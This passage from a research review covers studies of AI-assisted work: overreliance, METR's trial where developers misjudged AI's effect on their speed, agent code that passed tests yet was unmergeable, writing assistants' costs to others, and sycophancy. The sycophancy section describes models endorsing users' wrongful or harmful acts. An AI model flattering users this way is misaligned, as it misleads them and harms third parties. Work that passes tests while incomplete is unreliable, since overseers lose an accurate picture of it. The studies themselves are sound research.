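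But across three studies, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people both accept right answers and recover from wrong ones on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On another task, explanations raised confidence without making people more accurate. They may have helped on the LSAT because a reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites supporting research in which explanations prevented blind acceptance only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

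Uncertainty cues have a similar problem, since their value depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its mistakes. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues tried a different cue, showing some people what the AI concluded from the car's photographs and from its specifications separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people accepted the overall advice more often, though the researchers had designed the experiment so that agreement didn't predict whether the advice was right. Disagreement didn't change how often people accepted it. Overall, people shown the separate conclusions rejected 36% of the wrong advice, compared with 42% for the others, so showing the conclusions did some harm. The experiment can't show what people would do with a cue that did predict mistakes.

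Paying people to be right helps a little. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice, most of it wrong, nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Without a reward for accuracy, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it, and were more confident. With a reward, they consulted the AI less and were right more often, but still said "I don't know" far less than people without AI.

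Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking them to give their own first. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which such designs reduced overreliance but demanded more effort, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that such remedies often make a tool less usable and less popular. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several in AI-assisted writing and found that one made people worse at judging whether the work contained errors. That design, which drew attention to the assumptions behind the AI's plan, cut the odds of a correct judgment by 55%. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 51% of the time.

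Xu and colleagues split each question into parts and asked people only about the parts where the model was unsure. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three sets of questions that split naturally, such as questions about a long text. It did not improve accuracy on questions about deception, possibly because the parts covered what a conversation was about and not whether anyone was lying.

If handlers had to decide every claim themselves before seeing the assistant's answer, they would save hardly any time, and the insurer would lose most of the benefit it bought the assistant for. The insurer could keep most of that benefit by requiring a first attempt on only a random tenth of claims. By comparing the handlers' first and final answers on those claims, it would learn how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing the assistant's.

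## When users misjudge whether an assistant helped them

The insurer could also ask its handlers whether the assistant helps, and most companies do something like this. Star ratings, satisfaction surveys and renewed subscriptions all depend on what users believe an assistant did for them, and those beliefs can be badly wrong.

The gap between perceived and measured benefit is the difference between the improvement users think they got and the improvement measured in a trial. If claims handlers believe the assistant cuts their time per claim by 20% and the cut measured in a trial is 5%, the gap is 15 percentage points. Users can also underestimate the benefit, like the people who bid too little for a diagram tool after watching it work.

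Users find benefit hard to judge because they never see how the same job would have gone without the assistant.

Satisfaction is an even worse guide to time saved. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but around 60% thought it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied despite reporting a saving of only 30 minutes, while more than 100 who reported saving over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied. The engineers may have liked Copilot for good reasons other than speed, but a company that used satisfaction scores to measure time saved would be misled, even if the engineers' time estimates were perfect.

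### METR's trial of early 2025

The best evidence that users can get even the direction of the effect wrong comes from a small randomized field deployment, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, studied 16 programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had an average of five years' experience on their own project, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards.

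The trial went like this:

1. Each developer listed real jobs they wanted to do on their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours.
2. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided, job by job, whether they could use AI.
4. They did the work, usually while recording their screens, and submitted it to the project. Another developer typically reviewed it and could ask for changes.
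5. They reported how long they had spent before and after the review.
6. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help, so the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

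Listing the jobs before the coin toss avoided a problem in earlier field experiments, which had counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise both counts by making code wordier or splitting the work into smaller pieces, without getting any more done. Becker and colleagues instead measured the percentage change in the time a job took:

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

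A positive *S* means AI made the work slower. The developers finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the jobs with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. After adjusting for this, the slowdown was 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

The table applies the forecasts and results to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

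| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

The developers thought AI had cut their task time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%, a gap of 39 percentage points. Their estimate had barely changed after months of working with the tools.

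The interval includes a negligible slowdown, so the trial is weak evidence about how much AI slowed the developers down. It is better evidence that they misjudged AI's effect, because even a 2% slowdown is 22 points away from what they believed. But the trial had only 16 developers, and another 16 might have judged better.

They weren't bad at estimating time in general. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time jobs really took, both with AI and without. And the measured times were the developers' own reports, so between them they had written down the figures that contradicted their impression. Each had done only about 15 jobs, though, ranging from minutes to hours, and a 19% difference is hard to see in a list like that. (Other ways of measuring the time gave similar slowdowns.)

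### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews and comparisons between kinds of job. They found evidence for five of them:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, which probably led them to use it where it didn't pay.
- They already knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on the jobs they were most familiar with.
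- The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that AI did worse in them.
- AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.
- AI didn't know the unwritten conventions that experienced contributors carry in their heads.

The evidence went against six other explanations for the slowdown. For example, an unfamiliar editor doesn't seem to be the reason, since developers who used a similar editor with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI. Cheating was rare, with 3 cases in 54 recordings. The models the developers used were also not outdated at the time.

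For the remaining ten explanations, the evidence was mixed or missing. Some developers said the experiment had led them to overuse AI, but they slowed down about as much as the others. Developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to take part. AI may also have led developers to write bigger solutions. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use it, but those who said their tasks had grown in this way slowed down less. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations properly, so even the five likely ones are tentative.

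Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which matters a lot for whether the slowdown counts as a harm. A person might sensibly prefer 119 easy minutes to 100 hard ones and willingly accept the extra time. But these developers didn't know they were taking longer, and an employer who asked them wouldn't have found out either.

They might also not have noticed because the work took less effort. In 74 recordings that the researchers analyzed closely, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reading its output and doing nothing visible. Work may seem to go faster when the AI writes the code, though the trial didn't test this.

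### Code that passes the tests

The 2025 result surprised people partly because AI was doing so well on coding benchmarks. For its *Research Update* (2025), published that August, METR gave 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects to an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and working alone, then scored its work in two ways.

The first was to run automated tests, the usual method for a benchmark. The developer who originally did each job had written tests for it, and the agent's code passed all of them 38% of the time. For the second, METR staff read 15 of the agent's solutions and judged that the project could not merge any of them into its code without substantial extra work.

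Four of those 15 had passed the automated tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not work correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed. The original developers took about 78 minutes to do a whole job, so the benchmark method counted work as done when about a third of it was left.

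This doesn't fully explain the slowdown. Across all 15 solutions, METR estimated repairs at 42 minutes, still well under 78, so by that estimate the agent saved time even when it failed. But the estimates were rough, and staff made them by comparing the agent's code with a finished human solution. A developer doing real work has no such solution and must first find out what is wrong.

The staff who judged the code were also not the projects' maintainers, who decide what gets merged. METR (2026) repeated the exercise with four maintainers, who reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years ago and approved only 68% of them, so their judgments are a rather noisy measure too. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half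 of the AI code that passed the automated tests.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that works may fail them. Maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests for 27 jobs, and METR found this problem in only one, so the tests in this benchmark seem to have been too lenient much more often than too strict.

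All the models in the maintainers' study date from 2024 and 2025, and they had one attempt with no feedback. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems. But even for newer models, a benchmark score measures only what its tests check. A developer who sees the tests pass may also overlook what they don't check and believe that the job is nearly done.

### What is out of date, and what may not be

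By early 2026 METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up rather than slowing them down, although a later trial couldn't measure by how much because so many developers refused to work without it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

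Newer models also help people more than slightly older ones do. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure the total benefit, but quoting the 19% as the effect of today's tools is a mistake.

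There is very little evidence on whether users have become better at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR knows of only one study, the trial from early 2025, that has compared such reports with a field experiment on the same people, so the current gap between reported and measured speedups is unknown.

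Some signs suggest that people still overstate the benefit. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR leans toward thinking that knowing about the trial made them more accurate, but they may have overcorrected.

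The survey answers were fairly consistent with one another, and the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This is only weak evidence that respondents judged AI's benefit correctly, because the developers in the 2025 trial were also consistent, yet both their forecast of 24% and their later estimate of 20% were wrong.

Part of the problem is that survey questions about speed can overstate how much an assistant helped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. The researcher can truthfully report being ten times as fast. But they would never have spent ten hours on the chart, because it was worth only about an hour of their time, so they are hardly better off for having it. METR therefore also asked survey respondents how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were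 lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, describes another flaw. If a survey asks people whether they agree that AI makes them faster, those it slows down and those it doesn't affect will both disagree, so the survey can detect a benefit but not a harm. The review also found that developers often criticized the tools even where the reported effects on speed and output were good, so they aren't simply impressed by them.

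Estimates that don't rely on self-reports also have weaknesses. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, his estimate doesn't show that self-reports are accurate. METR (2026) cites a self-reported gain of around four times from Anthropic's documentation for its model Mythos Preview, and a true gain of "more than two" could be four or well below it.

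People sometimes judge an assistant's effect correctly. The Middlebury undergraduates who had studied with AI guessed its effect on their later test scores about right, whereas the Turkish students with the plain chatbot didn't notice that it had hurt theirs. Both groups felt able to answer the question, and a school couldn't have told from their answers alone which group to believe.

Users can't see how they would have done without help, and better models don't change that. The problem may even grow, because a programmer who last worked without AI two years ago has only a fading memory to compare with, and a new programmer has none.

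Users may also not see some of the harms. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes work records that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers' gains had persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The records are observational, so AI may not be the only cause. If it is a cause, though, a developer could be right about having finished sooner and still not know how long a colleague then spent checking the code.

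## Writing assistance and costs that fall on other people

Like coding assistants, writing assistants can save their users time while making things worse for other people, and a study that measures only the user's work will miss this harm. For example, a job post can take half as long to write but give applicants less information. Some harms appear only across many texts. If a thousand writers get their plots from the same model, each story may be good, but someone who reads them all will find them repetitive.

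### Job posts that took less effort

Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, report a randomized field deployment of a writing assistant on an online labor market, where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming or graphic design. The study covered employers who were starting their first post on the site, and about half of them were offered the option to have AI write a first draft. The employer typed a sentence or two about the job, and GPT-3.5 Turbo turned this into a full post that the employer could edit. About three-quarters of those offered the tool accepted, and most of them left the draft as it was.

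An earlier version of the paper, Wiles and Horton's *More, but Worse* (2024), gives detailed results for 181,962 employers who joined the trial in June and July 2023.

| | Not offered AI | Offered AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who published a post | 25% | 30% |
| Average time spent writing it | 8.1 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Median length | 56 words | 88 words |
| Applications per post | 16.4 | 17.3 |
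| Posts that led to a hire | 19% | 16% |
| Employers who hired anyone | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Employers posted more jobs in less time, but hired no more people. Jobseekers sent 106,565 more applications to employers in the AI group than to those in the control group, and applications per employer who hired someone rose from about 85 to about 110. In the 2025 version, Wiles and Horton estimate that the loss per post was six times the value of the time employers saved.

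MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* gives two reasons why fewer posts led to a hire. The tool encouraged posts from employers who had no real interest in hiring and only wanted to see who was available. It also wrote vaguer posts, for example asking for an energetic person with a software background rather than someone with four years' experience in particular programming languages.

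The evidence for the first reason is stronger. In the 2025 version, employers in the AI group were 19% more likely to post a job. If none of the extra posts had led to a hire and the others had done as well as before, the share of posts leading to a hire would have fallen by about 16%. It actually fell by 15%, so the extra posts alone could explain the drop. But if some of them did fill jobs, vaguer writing may also have prevented some hires.

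The tool also made it harder for jobseekers to tell which employers were serious. In the control group, employers who spent more time on a post usually wrote a longer one, and longer posts attracted more applicants. Jobseekers could reasonably take length as a sign of serious intent. AI drafts were all about the same length, however little time the employer had spent. Among posts written with AI, those that took the least time attracted more applicants.

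A newer model might ask employers what skills they need and write a more informative post, but it wouldn't restore this signal, because a careless employer would look even more serious. Wiles suggests charging employers ten cents or a dollar to use the tool, which might deter those who don't intend to hire.

### Résumés and cover letters

Writing assistance doesn't always mislead readers. *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) describes another randomized field deployment, which tested a tool that corrected jobseekers' writing but didn't write for them. The trial included 480,948 people joining an online labor market in the summer of 2021. Half of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions for fixing the spelling, grammar and style of their profile, which served as their résumé. The suggestions made them 8% more likely to get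 hired (interval 3% to 13%).

van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), an earlier draft of the same paper, contrasts two explanations. On the "signaling view", good writing is evidence of ability, so a tool that gives it to everyone should lead employers to hire worse workers. On the "clarity view", good writing only makes a person's abilities easier to see, so employers should be as satisfied as before.

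Employers' private ratings of the workers they hired averaged 8.84 out of 10 for those with the tool and 8.835 for those without it. This supports the clarity view, although the test is not very sensitive. Only about one in fourteen hires in the group with the tool would not have happened without it, so a few disappointing workers among them would hardly change the average.

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other jobseekers. They expected this effect to be small and perhaps even welcome, because the newcomers who got help were competing with established workers.

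A generative tool can write a tailored letter for someone who has barely read the job post. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* describes research by Galdin and Silbert, who used data from Freelancer.com to simulate a market in which writing takes no effort. In the simulation, the most able workers were hired 19% less often and the least able 14% more often. These figures are a model's predictions, and real employers might find other ways to judge applicants.

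AI's improvements to a cover letter may also fail to sway recruiters. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026) summarizes an experiment by economists at Tilburg University in which some jobseekers had access to ChatGPT while writing cover letters and others didn't. Recruiters from large Dutch companies thought the letters written with AI were better on average, but the writers' chances of getting a job didn't improve. AI had mostly improved the generic parts, whereas the recruiters cared about personal motivation and clarity.

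### Learning to write from AI's examples

The best evidence suggests that people who let AI write their cover letters get better, rather than worse, at writing them. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports three online randomized experiments with more than 7,000 people in total.

In one of them, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing. Some then practiced by rewriting a bad cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles instantly. Others rewrote it alone or didn't practice. Afterward, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI. The people who practiced with AI typed about a quarter as much during practice as those who practiced alone, yet their new letters were 0.38 SD better. The next day the gap was 0.41 SD. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two-thirds predicted that practicing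 alone would teach more.

Another of the experiments suggests that people learned from the examples. Those who only looked at a letter the AI had rewritten improved as much as those who practiced with the tool. A finished letter shows how the principles are applied, but Lira and colleagues point out that the final answer to a math or programming problem often doesn't show how to reach it. That may be why students who copied answers in the Turkish trial learned less.

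The gain may be overstated. Practicing alone was a weak comparison because it taught people no more than not practicing at all, although in the remaining experiment AI also did better than feedback from professional editors, by 0.20 SD. GPT-4o graded the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied, which could favor people who had seen the tool's work. Human judges saw a smaller difference. When they picked the letter in each pair that was more likely to earn an interview, they chose letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters from the group that practiced alone 50% of the time.

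A letter can win one of these comparisons only if another letter loses. If every applicant practiced with the tool, all their letters might be better, but the number of interviews would not increase.

### Good stories that are too alike

Suppose a magazine editor needs four stories for the next issue. The table shows four writers' plots and scores out of 10, invented for this example, from readers who each see one story.

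| Writer | Plot without AI | Score | Plot with AI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A ghost fails its exams | 6 | A girl finds a door in a library | 7 |
| Ben | Someone steals a bicycle | 5 | A boy finds a door in a library | 7 |
| Carla | A river floods every birthday | 4 | A girl finds a door in an attic | 7 |
| Dev | A magician loses a rabbit | 7 | A magician loses a rabbit | 7 |

With AI, the average score rises from 5.5 to 7 and no writer does worse. But collective diversity, the variety across the whole set, falls, leaving the editor with only two different stories to print.

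To measure this, researchers use a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers reflecting its meaning. They then compare two lists, *A* and *B*, by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

Wiles and Horton found that average similarity between job posts rose from 0.753 to 0.767 when employers could use AI, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones score around 0. The increase is about a tenth of the distance between the most unusual post and the most typical one.

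In the best-known experiment on variety, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people online to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. One group worked without AI, another could get one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could get up to five. Readers rated the third group's stories 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful (roughly, publishable) than those written without AI. The least creative writers gained the most. Stories in both AI groups were also more alike, by about a tenth of the range of similarity among stories written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories.

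Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch found larger losses of variety when they reanalyzed five earlier brainstorming experiments for a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In one, participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, all the ideas from people working without AI were unique, compared with 6% of those from ChatGPT users. Nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The toy task is an extreme case, but ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less varied in 37 of the paper's 45 comparisons. Participants often typed similar prompts, so the model isn't the only cause of the overlap.

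Most other experiments have also found that AI assistance reduces variety. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six of them, with 1,017 participants, and found a fall of 0.86 SD, or 0.66 SD without one outlier. However, in an experiment by Ashkinaze, Gilbert and colleagues (2024) with more than 800 people, those who saw many ideas from ChatGPT before thinking of their own produced a more varied set, though their individual ideas were no more creative. This may be because they saw the ideas only as examples, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers asked for an idea to start their story from.

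What the AI contributes seems to matter. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors. The table shows how similar each metaphor was to the rest of its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| | No AI | AI suggests the metaphor | AI only helps explain the writer's own metaphor |
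|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Variety fell only when AI supplied the ideas, although its help with explanations made the wording more alike. Writers also got better ratings when AI supplied the ideas, so they have a reason to use it in the way that reduces variety. Dong and Yakura also gave models the participants' backgrounds and asked the models to write metaphors, but every simulated group was less varied than every human one, so simulated writers couldn't replace the people in this experiment.

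Some ways to reduce the sameness of AI-assisted writing look promising. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, found that essays stayed more varied when writers had two assistants in different roles instead of one. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people removed some of the sameness by editing the AI's drafts, and an incentive to be original made their texts more varied still.

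Evidence from real use is scarcer. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), an observational study, compared countries where a petition site introduced a writing tool with countries where it hadn't. Similarity between petitions rose by 23%, but their outcomes did not change.

### More code to review

In software companies, one programmer usually reviews another's code before the company uses it, so records can show whether faster writing creates more work for reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied such records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Their observational study uses difference-in-differences to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all.

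After firms adopted coding agents, programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The amount of finished work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether tasks had become bigger, which could have hidden a gain, and found no sign that they had.

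The main weakness is that firms chose when to adopt the agents. If many adopted them at the start of a large project, then even without AI they would have had more code and more reviewing but few finished features for a while. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on things like legal and security approval, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth.

Quartz (2026) reports a similar result from a study of more than 100,000 developers, in which the latest AI tools raised lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. The researchers attribute the gap to steps that people still do by hand. They expect better AI to help with those steps too (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

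### Randomizing teams and markets

Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and a coin toss gives 50 of them a writing assistant. Those with the assistant get 6 jobs and those without it get 4. The trial would show that the assistant raises a person's chance of getting a job from 8% to 12%. But if all 100 had the assistant, there would still be only 10 jobs.

Let $Y(d,s)$ be a person's average chance of a job, where $d$ is 1 if they have the assistant and 0 if they don't, and $s$ is the share of all applicants who have it. The trial measures

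$$Y(1,\tfrac{1}{2}) - Y(0,\tfrac{1}{2}) = 12\% - 8\% = 4 \text{ points}$$

whereas the effect of giving the assistant to everyone is

$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = 10\% - 10\% = 0$$

A trial that randomizes individuals can still detect some costs to others. Wiles and Horton could count the extra applications because the site recorded jobseekers' actions as well as employers'. Doshi and Hauser could compare the variety of stories written with and without AI because people wrote them separately, so the AI users' stories show roughly what people would write if everyone used AI.

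Comparing the two groups doesn't work when both depend on the same people. If half the programmers on a team have a coding agent and the same colleagues review everybody's code, slower reviews delay both halves, so comparing them doesn't show the delay.

A company could instead randomize whole teams and compare the total hours they spend on each finished feature, including review. A hiring site could randomize job categories and compare total hires and the number of applications per hire. It could also give the assistant to nobody in some categories, half the employers in others and everyone in the rest. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that collective diversity declines as more people use the same AI agent. A trial in which 10% of writers have an assistant might therefore find almost no loss of variety, even if the loss would be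 large at 90%.

The drawback is a much smaller sample, as with randomizing teachers rather than students. A company with 40 teams could detect only fairly large effects. A hiring site would have more data, but some jobseekers apply in several categories, and time they waste on vague posts in one leaves less time to apply in another.

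## Sycophancy: what trials with people add to benchmark scores

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, a bad answer can harm a person who never sees the conversation. For example, a chatbot might tell a man who shouted at his sister that he was only setting a boundary. He might then feel better, give the conversation five stars and never apologize, and his sister would have no chance to rate it.

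Sycophancy means affirming a user's views, actions or work beyond what the facts warrant. It takes at least four forms:

- **Agreeing with a false claim.** A user insists that Nice is the capital of France, and the assistant gives up its correct answer.
- **Endorsing an action.** The assistant tells someone who lied to a friend that they did the right thing.
- **Praising work.** It calls a weak poem moving because the user wrote it.
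- **Accepting a question's framing.** A user asks how to make a partner less needy, and the assistant offers tips without asking what the partner wanted.

A reply can show one form of sycophancy without another. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's claim but endorses the user's action. Models' scores on different forms don't always rise together. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. It validated users in 94% of replies under both instructions, but the stronger instructions raised the share of replies that accepted the user's framing from 59% to 72%.

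Warmth is different from sycophancy, since a doctor can be kind while telling a patient to stop drinking, and a curt assistant can agree with nonsense. But people may not separate the two when they judge a chatbot. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, includes excitement as one facet of sycophancy, alongside uncritical agreement and obsequiousness. Under the definition used here, an excited assistant that corrects the user's mistakes isn't sycophantic.

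Agreement isn't sycophantic when the user is right. Suppose a nurse refuses to give a dose that looks ten times too high, and the dose really is a mistake. The doctor is annoyed. If the nurse asks a chatbot for reassurance that evening, a warm "Yes, you were right" isn't sycophantic, because it's true.

If the same assistant would also have said yes to a nurse who was wrong, however, its reassurance is weak evidence that this nurse was right. Suppose the nurse starts out 50% sure of having been right. If an assistant says yes to 90% of people who were right and 10% of people who were wrong, its yes should make the nurse 90% sure. If those rates are 95% and 50%, its yes should make the nurse only about 66% sure. The nurse can't tell from one reply which kind of assistant gave it, but a tester can find out by asking about cases where the user is wrong or by describing the same case from both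 sides. Naveed and Fain described 1,591 disputes to GPT-5.4-mini from each party's point of view. Without any special instructions, it told both parties that they weren't at fault in 25% of the disputes.

### What a benchmark score counts

Cheng and colleagues ran the best-known benchmark of this kind on 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. They used three sets of text:

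- 3,027 requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them posts where readers had voted that they were
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature

Another model sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that clearly affirm the action}}{\text{replies that clearly affirm it} + \text{replies that clearly do not}}$$

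On the requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, while the voters sided with the poster in none. The paper's headline finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure is best read as percentage points, because a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts, for which there was no human comparison.

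The rate leaves out replies that take no clear side, so for the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice counted. Reddit voters can also be wrong about who was at fault, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other judges.

The endorsement rate, like any score for a model's replies, can't show whether the man believes the chatbot or whether he would have apologized to his sister anyway.

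### What one conversation did to people

Cheng and colleagues tested how affirmation affects people in three online randomized experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum, as the person readers had judged to be wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had prompted the chatbot to either affirm or disapprove of what the participant had done.

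Afterward, people rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing or changing their behavior. The table shows how much affirmation affected these ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
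| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the affirming chatbot more. In the live chats, they were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. The first experiment varied the warmth of the reply separately from its content, and warmth had no detectable effect on either outcome in the table. In the second, some people believed that a human had written the reply, and affirmation influenced them about as much as it did the others.

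The effects in real conflicts were between a third and two-thirds as large as those in imagined ones. This may be because people who lived through a conflict have more information about it than a chatbot's verdict. The difference also suggests caution about experiments in which people only imagine a situation.

The bigger problem is that the study compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the opposite side, so the gap of 1.04 points could come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In an earlier draft, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that if a user writes "I think X. What should I do?", an assistant that only offers suggestions seems to accept X. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

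It isn't clear, either, how much of the drop in people's willingness to repair the relationship was a harm. Most people would agree that the user owed an apology in the imagined disputes, but nobody knew who had been at fault in the real ones, and a person in the nurse's position loses nothing by not apologizing. The main outcomes were also intentions that people reported minutes after the chat, and the researchers didn't check later whether anyone had reconciled.

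### Large gaps on benchmarks, small differences in people

Naveed and Fain tested the same assistants on benchmarks and with people, which is rare. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the model without special instructions, and accuracy-first, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions that they created with written instructions. In one online experiment, 200 people each discussed three debatable policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. In another, 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one version.

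| | Accuracy first | No special instructions | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: correct answers after a simulated user keeps objecting | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Discussions in which people changed their opinion rating | 36% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| Discussions in which people became less confident | 14% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Improvement in email score, out of 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

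The benchmark scores differ greatly between the assistants, but the results in the rows about opinions and emails are nearly the same. Someone who had seen only the benchmark scores would probably have expected the strongly sycophantic assistant to do much more damage.

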